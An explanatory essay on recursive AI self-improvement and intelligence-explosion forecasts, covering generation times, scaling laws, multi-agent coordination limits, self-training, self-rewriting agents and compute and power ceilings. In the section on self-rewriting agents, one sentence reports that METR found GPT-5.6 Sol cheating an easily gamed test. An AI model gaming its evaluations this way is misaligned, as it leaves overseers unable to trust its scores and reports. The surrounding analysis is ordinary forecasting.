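Any minimum generation time, however short, prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time. The research loop still speeds up when r is above 1, but the times at which the smooth equation reaches infinity, such as 4.1 years when r is 3, no longer apply.

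### Rounds that get 10% shorter

Suppose the first round takes six months, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and every round doubles capability. If rounds can keep getting shorter indefinitely, infinitely many of them take a total of 60 months. If no round can take less than a month, they stop getting shorter near month 50, after 17 doublings, when capability is about 131,000 times its starting level. From then on it doubles every month, which is exponential growth. The table shows the number of doublings completed by different dates.

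| Length of the rounds | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 60 | Month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Shrinking to a minimum of three months | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Shrinking to a minimum of one month | 4 | 8 | 15 | 27 | 39 |
| Shrinking with no minimum | 4 | 8 | 15 | infinite | – |

The last two rows are identical for the first four years, so someone who measured only capability during that time couldn't tell whether a minimum existed. Ord makes the more general point that whether growth is singular depends on every later stage, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth rate would be rising, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite.

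People can also easily read too much into shrinking intervals. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes Gerald Hawkins's equation, based on five data points, for the dates of fundamental changes in human thinking. Each interval is a quarter as long as the one before, so infinitely many changes would happen by 2053.

### From acceleration to an S-curve

The example above can illustrate the four phases of Ord's curve if we add a ceiling of 40 doublings, about a trillion times the starting level.

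At first, people do the research and capability doubles every six months. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shrink from six months to one, and growth is super-exponential until about month 50. The rounds then stay at one month, and growth is exponential at machine speed for about 20 more doublings. From around month 70, the ceiling visibly slows growth. Capability passes half the ceiling at about month 73 and 90% of it three months later, levelling off as a logistic curve does.

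A forecast of ever-faster growth made in month 40 would be right for another ten months. Growth would eventually level off, as an S-curve forecast predicts, but capability would first rise about a billionfold.

In the example, the acceleration stops abruptly when the rounds shorten to one month. Ord expects the growth rate to level off gradually instead as it approaches its maximum. The growth rate would then follow an S-curve, years before capability followed one too.

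The machine-speed phase is the least certain part of the curve. It is exponential only if every round brings the same proportional gain, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't derive from anything more basic. If r is above 1, each round brings a larger gain than the last, so growth keeps speeding up even at the minimum generation time, though without a singularity. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and growth slows. Steady exponential growth can last only if r stays close to 1. Otherwise, the phase may be just a brief transition from speeding up to slowing down, which could happen because r falls or experiments run short of chips.

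### How short could a round be?

How long one round of AI improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord gives examples ranging from seconds to decades, though his times are illustrations rather than measurements. An agent could redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. Improving pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from data, would take months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades.

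Estimates of pretraining time are slightly better supported. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, training a leading model took about three months in March 2025, and one to two years passed between frontier models. Releases now come faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, with several other models in between. However, a company can make a new version by training an existing model further, so the gap between releases isn't necessarily the time a full round takes.

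That extra training, called post-training, starts from a finished model, so its rounds can probably be shorter than pretraining rounds. Ord gives no figure for their length, but suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times for both kinds of training.

The loops that include chip technology and chip production may be stronger than the software loop alone, but their rounds are the slowest. Past waves of growth in chip density lasted nine years on average. AI might design a better chip for an existing factory much sooner, but the factory would still have to make the chip before any AI could run on it. New factories take years to build.

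The fastest improvement loop doesn't necessarily determine how quickly AI improves overall. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Suppose the best possible scaffold makes any model three times as useful, and an agent can find it in a day. Each new model then gets the same threefold gain, but any further gain requires another new model. The scaffold raises capability without raising its long-run growth rate.

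If scaffolds and post-training can't sustain AI progress without new pretraining, the pace of improvement depends mostly on how long pretraining takes. The pace could jump if they became strong enough to sustain progress alone. Fermi's pile worked in a similar way. The few neutrons that came late set its pace, and it would have sped up if the prompt neutrons had been enough to sustain the chain reaction without them.

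### Would retraining stop the acceleration?

Davidson argues that the need to train new models from scratch would slow the loop without stopping it, because better algorithms can also make training faster. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time.

His central estimate is that once AI does all the research, efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In the equation for the research loop, this corresponds to an r of 1.5 when λ is 0.6. If training also has to become twice as fast, one more doubling must go towards shorter runs. That brings the total to six, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. In an extreme case, where the pace would otherwise double with each doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the number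 of doublings needed from one to two.

The delay is much longer if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson modelled this case with a simple spreadsheet, assuming that efficiency initially doubles every two to six weeks. The table shows how many months efficiency takes to reach infinity in the model.

| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
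|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, Davidson thinks the intelligence explosion will probably take at least ten months. He leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as more efficient ways to run a finished model, and these could shorten that time.

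His spreadsheet reaches infinity only because training time in it can shrink without limit. With any minimum training time, each entry in the last two columns would be "never", although the first few doublings might take about as long as before. Cutting a 100-day run to one day uses up a hundredfold gain in efficiency. The company must also be able to spread the work over enough chips, and Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow the loop much more if it can't. Extra chips can't shorten training indefinitely, because training consists of many small adjustments to the model, each starting from the result of the last.

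Eth and Davidson's longer report for Forethought also treats training time as a bottleneck that companies may be able to work around, so the disagreement with Ord is fairly narrow. Both sides expect training to get faster. Ord adds that it must eventually stop getting faster, but none of them can say whether training would then take a week or an hour.

### Overlapping rounds and continuous gains

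Rounds of improvement can overlap because companies begin one model before finishing the last. Davidson notes that researchers can keep improving algorithms while a model is training. This overlap brings more releases per year without shortening a full round by the same amount. Suppose two teams each need six months per model and start three months apart. The company then releases a model every three months, but a model released in January can help from the beginning only with one released in July or later. It may also speed up the final stages of a model already under way.

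Many gains also arrive continuously, since engineers can use a better tool as soon as they have it. Ord models this with a smooth equation that includes a delay, so today's progress depends on how capable AI was some time ago. A fixed delay rules out singular growth just as a fixed round does. If the delay is one month, progress during the coming month depends only on capability levels AI has already reached. Those are finite, so capability will still be finite when the month ends, and the same reasoning applies to every month after.

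The objection has more force when the delays vary. If some improvements help within minutes, the minimum delay is only minutes, which would hardly restrain growth. Ord replies that such quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of gains. This seems right for scaffolds, but it is a judgement about how much each loop can achieve, which his theorem doesn't settle.

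### How much does a singularity matter?

Ruling out a singularity may make little practical difference, since hardly anyone expected real capability to become infinite. Sandberg points out that the equations of gravity also contain singularities. Physicists still use those equations and treat the infinities as a sign of where the theory stops applying.

Growth could also be too fast for people to cope with even if it fell short of a singularity. Solomonoff illustrated what a hundredfold larger research community might mean by listing the main advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asking readers to imagine getting them all in one year.

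In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said that RSI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it allows growth at any finite speed. The loop's top speed depends on how short a round can actually get. In the example with shrinking rounds, a minimum of one month instead of three adds 19 doublings by the end of the sixth year, making the AI about half a million times as capable as it would be with the three-month minimum.

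## What scaling problems do growing digital systems meet?

Adding computing power, agents or training data to an AI project usually helps, but each addition tends to help less than the last. Prediction errors fall slowly as computing power grows, and the steps that nobody has sped up take a growing share of the time. Agents interfere with one another, and models run short of answers that a computer can check. Most of these problems slow the self-improvement loop or cap its speed. The clearest limits apply to particular training methods, and researchers have already raised some of them.

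### The price of a lower loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how poor those predictions are. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct piece a probability of about 5%, compared with about 22% at a loss of 1.5.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study whose advice on model size later proved mistaken, also found that when developers make the best use of their training compute, C, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. This relationship held over a hundred-millionfold range of compute.

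Better algorithms can replace some of those chips, and a millionfold gain takes only about twenty doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The power law therefore slows progress, but any loss above zero can still be reached.

A real model's loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss curve to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it. Later studies often divide the loss into a floor that no amount of compute removes and a remainder that keeps shrinking as compute grows.

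*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same data with and without a floor on the loss. Without a floor, the exponent was 0.044, so halving the loss would take about 7 million times the compute. With a floor, the exponent was 0.065, and halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about 43,000 times the compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

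The exponent can also change with scale. In the *Logarithmic-time Schedules* data, it was about 0.115 for small models and 0.032 for large ones, so a forecast based on the small models would have been far too optimistic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the scaling law as a description of a particular range rather than a universal rule.

### Small errors and long tasks

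Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. METR's time horizon rose about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from about four minutes to about 12 hours. Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting loss by the same factor would require about 10^45 times the compute.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) explains how slow gains on single steps can produce fast gains on long tasks. If a model can't correct its mistakes, halving its error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. Ord similarly compares the time horizon to a mean time between failures. Each doubling of task length therefore needs only half the accuracy gain of the one before.

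Researchers tested how long language models could keep repeating a simple step, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was correct in fewer than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones of the same family, although all of them could do a single step.

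Accuracy also fell during a run. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

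The addition example shows that the length of tasks a model can complete can grow rapidly even while its loss falls slowly, and that changing the training method can remove a weakness that persists in larger models. But adding numbers is very different from AI research, where a model can often notice and repair its mistakes, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the error rate will keep halving.

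### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The returns to this training have a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on mathematics problems. The share of problems a model solved followed an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000.

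Their best method had a ceiling of about 61% on a model with 8 billion parameters. That ceiling applied only to this combination of model, method and training problems, and a larger model had a higher one.

A small technical change could also raise the ceiling. The chips generating answers and the chips updating the model rounded numbers differently, so they calculated slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Extending the earlier curve would have correctly predicted the limit of that method but underestimated what reinforcement learning could reach. Most of the other changes that Khatri and colleagues tried affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, not where the ceiling was.

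Companies can also spend compute on a finished model by letting it attempt each problem many times. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on BoxNet, a puzzle task. An untrained base model solved 3.8% of the puzzles on its first attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. If every puzzle had been equally difficult, the model would have solved 98% of them within a hundred attempts. It evidently had almost no chance of solving most of the puzzles on any given attempt, so further attempts at those achieve very little.

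Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the two BoxNet figures to 9.9% and 51%. But on mathematics, it usually improved the model's first attempt while reducing the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts. Extra attempts are also useful only if a person or program can recognise the correct answer among them.

### The part that nobody speeds up

Amdahl's law gives the total speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

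1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If a tenth of the work stays as slow as before, the total speedup is at most tenfold, even if the rest takes no time. A step that stays slow limits the speed of a research loop in the same way.

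The usual reply in computing is that people with faster machines take on bigger jobs. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) describes John Gustafson's version of the law, in which the parallel part of the work grows with the number of processors. If a tenth of a job can't run in parallel and the rest grows to fill 1,000 processors, the machine does about 900 times as much work as a single processor would in the same time. An AI company could similarly test far more ideas in each project, which would make each project more productive but wouldn't deliver the result of the slow step any sooner.

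The same arithmetic applies to what the research improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, so they expect "growth spurts". Suppose that 99% of the compute goes into a component AI can improve and 1% into one it can't. If the first becomes twice as efficient every month, overall efficiency almost doubles in the first month. After five months it is 24 times its starting level, close to the 32 it would have reached if everything had improved. After ten months it is 91 times its starting level instead of 1,024, and it can never pass 100.

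A spurt can also end because a component is nearly as good as it can be. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. They expect the biggest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in running finished models faster, and smaller ones where testing takes many, such as in designing new kinds of model.

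The limit lasts only as long as the neglected component stays the same. After ten months in the example, that component uses 91% of the remaining compute, so researchers have a strong reason to work on it. Doubling its efficiency would have made almost no difference at the start, but now it would nearly double overall efficiency. Another spurt depends on whether AI can help with that component too.

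### Agents that get in each other's way

Amdahl's law assumes that workers cost nothing to coordinate. The computer performance analyst Neil Gunther added two costs, waiting for shared resources and keeping every worker's information consistent with everyone else's. His formula, as given in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) but with different letters, puts the output of n workers, compared with one, at:

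n / (1 + w(n − 1) + vn(n − 1))

Here w is the slowdown from waiting and v is the slowdown from maintaining consistency. The last term grows with the number of pairs of workers, which is 45 for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand. The table uses invented values of 0.02 for w and 0.0001 for v.

| Workers | Output with no costs | With waiting only | With waiting and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
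| 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 34 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 48 | 8.3 |

Waiting limits output to 50 times that of one worker. With the second factor included, output peaks at about 100 workers, and a thousand workers produce slightly less than ten times as much as one.

Small teams of AI agents show a similar pattern. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming tasks. Under Amdahl's law, five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can run in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast when only 20% can. The agents gained most from the independent tasks and almost nothing from tasks that had to be done in order. Teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit even on the independent tasks, although the researchers had divided up the work for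 them.

Splitting a fixed budget among agents helps only if the work divides naturally. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four types of team in 260 configurations, giving each team the same total budget as a single agent. On financial analysis, separate agents could look into news, company filings and operations, and teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every type of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%. Across all tests, teams did 0.3% worse on average.

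Kim and colleagues report one measure on which agents that worked separately multiplied errors 17.2-fold and agents with a coordinator multiplied them 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. A direct comparison of failure rates gives a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger figures also did not help predict success after the analysis controlled for other differences between teams. The experiment is better evidence that coordination uses up a budget than that errors spread out of control.

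Coordination is hardest when each agent holds only part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gave teams such fragments to combine and compared their success rate with that of a single agent that had all the information. The success rate was 15% to 49% lower for teams of two, and 80% to 100% lower for teams of 50 on the harder tasks.

Much larger teams can still be useful. *Agensh* (2026) gave agents six hours to recreate pandoc, a document converter. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents' version passed 51%, and 1,024 agents' version passed 55%. The larger teams were also faster. Eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute checkpoint, and 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.4, though this is a crude estimate because the checkpoints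 were so far apart.

These results don't point to a single best team size. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, found that agents building web applications each read and wrote the least text on average in teams of about eight, but this doesn't measure the quality of their software. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that the largest team was never the best, and recommends using only as many experiment agents as the available compute can keep busy.

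In the largest example, OpenAI had about ten thousand agents working at once in the group that produced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from group to group. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the number of agents contributed. *Avalon-M1* also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to a hundred. Scores kept rising as the teams grew, but with diminishing returns.

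### Doing the same work twice

Agents waste effort when they choose the same task. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes while rewriting a piece of software. Within 13 minutes they had both built the same two features, and the duplicates added nothing to the best score. One agent had announced in the notes that it was working on the second feature, but the other would have seen this only if it had reread them at the right moment.

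A deeper cause is that copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models' research ideas cluster in a few narrow areas, and suggests that adding agents may not solve this. The copies may also share blind spots, which *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) lists as one reason that adding agents stops helping. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the estimates of a million agents is no more accurate than averaging ten independent estimates.

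Better organisation recovers some of the loss. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up low-level programs for AI chips. Teams that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of agents working independently. Separate experiments also suit parallel work. *ENPIRE* (2026) let each agent test its own idea on its own robot and copy successful methods from the others. Adding more pairs of agents and robots sharply reduced the time needed to find a good method. These approaches can raise the cap on speed a lot, though they don't remove it.

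### Chips that wait for each other

Training one large model on thousands of chips raises the same difficulties. Each chip typically works on part of a batch of text, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can start. If the batch stays the same size, adding chips leaves each one with less to do between exchanges, so communication takes up a larger share of the time.

A bigger batch gives every chip more to do, but beyond a critical size the extra text improves the model very little. For the largest models Kaplan and colleagues could train, the critical batch was about one to two million tokens (pieces of text). It grew about 27-fold each time the loss halved. They calculated that a billionfold increase in compute would require fewer than twice as many training steps, so almost all of the added compute could be used in parallel. The later Chinchilla result implies that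 models need much more training data, which probably means more steps than this.

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers and those that update the model can be left waiting for each other. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting by sending each update immediately, even to chips halfway through an answer. Training became considerably more efficient, but the ceiling on the model's performance hardly changed. The updating chips could run up to eight steps ahead before the outdated answers did more harm than the waiting.

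### Training on a model's own answers

The loop also needs training data for new models. People write a limited amount of text, so companies have models produce more. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a method in which a model writes many mathematics problems with answers, a checking step discards those with wrong answers, and the next model trains on the rest.

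This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model answers 20% of its problems correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers are right, so the next model learns from better material than the last one could produce unaided. If the checker accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the share would stay at 20%. The checker can't recognise the wrong answers it accepts, and repeated training on them could reinforce the same mistakes.

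A model trained on its own unchecked output can get worse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences and uses a certain expression in one out of every 1,000 on average. There is a 37% chance that the expression doesn't appear at all, in which case a successor trained only on those sentences won't learn it. Over many generations, rare knowledge disappears and the output becomes more uniform. This is called model collapse. It is mainly a risk of careless self-training, because developers can keep the original human text in the training data and use a reliable checker, which adds information the model didn't have.

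Reinforcement learning, a form of self-training in which answers are checked, can also make a model's approaches less varied. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question before and after 200 steps of training on mathematics, and found that the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared among the original model's 16. Some of these strategies may have been new to the model, while others may have been too rare to appear in so small a sample.

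The number of rounds that bring gains depends on the task. Khatri and colleagues' longest run was still following its predicted curve after 7,400 training steps. Other kinds of repetition stop helping much sooner. *AI for Auto-Research* reports that three rounds are often enough when agents criticise and revise research ideas.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that in automated research, four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks but brought no gain on the fourth, speeding up the training of a small language model. Progress then flattened, even when the agents could communicate, and 30 more proposals from each improved the result by only 1.4%. Clearing the agents' accumulated sessions helped the team make progress again. Even on one task where parallel agents had kept improving, the team that cleared its sessions finished 15% ahead. A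 plateau can therefore come from the way agents work rather than from a shortage of possible improvements.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some agents work on their own scaffold instead of a model's training. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of a coding agent, tests each version on a benchmark and keeps an archive of versions to build on. It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. A similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, went from 17% to 53%.

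Later systems have reached 56.7% and 78.3% on another selection of problems. They also used different underlying models, so these scores don't measure how far self-rewriting has advanced. Researchers have also changed how such agents choose what to rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a version by its whole line of descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from several of its attempts at once, or from how an agent of another lineage handled the same task.

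These systems improve only part of themselves. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its language model unchanged. The machine's results are compatible with Ord's expectation that an agent would soon run out of ways to improve its scaffold, but we can't tell from a rise in benchmark score from 20% to 50% where the gains would end. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is better at finding the next improvement.

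All these systems depend on a test. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also has models propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Such a search can go wrong if the test is easy to cheat, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, so AIDE² keeps a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. This kind of search can't select the best candidates when no program can score the work.

### Data that doesn't exist yet

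Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion. Much of what an AI researcher or chip engineer knows is unwritten, or depends on studies that nobody has run. He expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

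Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for AI developers, already sees a shortage of experts. His company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire.

Davidson is more optimistic. He expects AI to find ways to learn from far less data, because people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's cars needed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the teenager has already spent years learning how the physical world behaves. It still shows that much more efficient learning is possible, though it is little help in predicting how soon AI could discover it. He also expects money to help, and AI companies' spending on outside data has already risen to billions of dollars a year.

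Past progress partly supports his side. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has let models get more out of the same data. But they also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms, because results there are easy to check, and much more slowly at other work. The loop could then speed up without the economy growing to match. Reed's delays would lengthen each round of improvement without limiting how far improvement could go.

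### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert bases a forecast on several of these problems. He agrees that models are becoming central to their own development. But he expects friction to use up more of the gains as companies add compute and agents, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

His first reason is that AI is good at improving one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when a gain in one area must not harm another. He also remembers that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, software meant to design neural networks automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

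He also doubts that a company could direct 10,000 agents at one problem. A researcher can make good use of three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI managers to reach the same limit. Finally, people will still have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, though he considers this a smaller source of friction.

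OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes counts against the claim about 10,000 agents, although people did much of the directing. The "more linear than exponential" claim is also hard to test, because recent progress is linear on the ECI but exponential in METR's time horizon. Lambert's case is stronger as an argument about coordination overhead and the narrow range of things AI can optimise than as a forecast of a particular curve.

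The main reply is that new methods have repeatedly overcome such limits. Lambert's own account includes several: much larger models by 2023, reasoning models by 2025, and then coding agents that sped up the whole development process. Reasoning also fixed models' tendency to repeat their own mistakes, which increasing their size had not. A forecaster who looked only at the limits of the current method would have underestimated progress each time.

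But people developed those methods, using a growing supply of chips, and a self-sustaining loop would need AI to find the next methods. Lambert and Reed both doubt AI will be good at this. None of the improvements Karpathy's agent made to his small model was novel. The Navier–Stokes result suggests agents can help produce something new when the goal is precise and mathematicians can check the proof. A new way of training models is harder to judge, because its advantage may become clear only after someone has paid to try it on a very large model.

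## How much room is left before resources or physics set a ceiling?

Limits on money and electricity will probably slow the growth of computing power by about 2030, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. The physical limits on chips are much further off, at perhaps a million times today's efficiency. Software may have even more room to improve, but estimates of how much are largely guesswork.

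### How long the build-out can last

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure used in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Companies can achieve such growth by buying more or better chips, running them for longer, or giving one model a larger share of them.

Making training runs longer and giving them a larger share of compute will soon stop helping. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. Using all of it would give a one-time tenfold increase, equal to about 19 months of growth at the recent pace, and would leave no chips for experiments. A run that lasts too long also does worse than one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. If these improve tenfold a year, the best length for a run is about five months. In a 2025 analysis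 cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Emberson and Edelman expected training runs to stop getting longer by around 2027.

After that, most of the growth has to come from spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the four companies plan to raise their capital spending 77% from the previous year. Some of the $725 billion isn't for AI, but other companies buy AI chips too, so the total is a reasonable starting point for a rough calculation. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, spending has to triple every year for the amount of computing power bought to grow 4.2-fold annually. The table shows how long that could last in a world economy that produces about $120 trillion a year and invests about a quarter of it.

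| Yearly growth in computing power bought | Yearly growth in spending | Time to reach 10% of world output | Time to reach all the world's investment | Time to reach all world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.77-fold (the 2026 rate) | 4.9 years | 6.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 4.2-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 5-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |

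Nobody would spend the world's entire output on chips, so growth of four- to fivefold a year could hardly continue beyond 2029. Spending on a single training run could keep growing for a few more years because it starts from a smaller base. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million in 2024. If that cost tripled every year, it would reach nearly 1% of world output in 2031 and exceed total world output in 2036.

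Electricity leaves a similar amount of room. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. If computing power per watt improves by 40% a year, keeping up the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute would take about three times as much power each year. If one training run used all of Colossus 2, a run four years later would need about 77 gigawatts, roughly 15% of average electricity use in the United States. Companies could spread a run over many sites, but they would still need the power plants and transmission lines.

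Capital and computing power take time to build up, even when investors want more of both. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI and the economy affect each other, represents this delay with adjustment costs. A shortage of one component can also delay the rest. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) count memory and data transfer as limits alongside power and cooling, since a processor has to wait if its memory can't supply data fast enough.

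These shortages would slow the growth of computing power without setting a ceiling. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and chips kept improving by 40% a year, the amount of computing power bought annually would still grow by 44% a year. Its doubling time would rise from just under six months to about 23 months.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute. In the long run, this gives:

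growth rate of horizon = s × (growth rate of training compute + r × growth rate of experimental compute)

Here s is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the return to research, with experimental compute as the research effort. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. In the slowdown just described, the horizon would take about four times as long to double.

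The forecast requires s to stay constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose by roughly the same proportion with each doubling of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, but by less among the largest models. Part of that shortfall came from Meta training large and small models on the same amount of text. Correcting for this improved the fit, though Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

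They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is currently shorter, so more of its growth falls in the slow period. For example, if the growth rate halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due in 2032 would arrive four years late.

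Newer data suggest the dates are too late. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If horizons double every four months, the best models would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, about 14 months later, before the projected slowdown starts. The slowdown could still delay more distant milestones.

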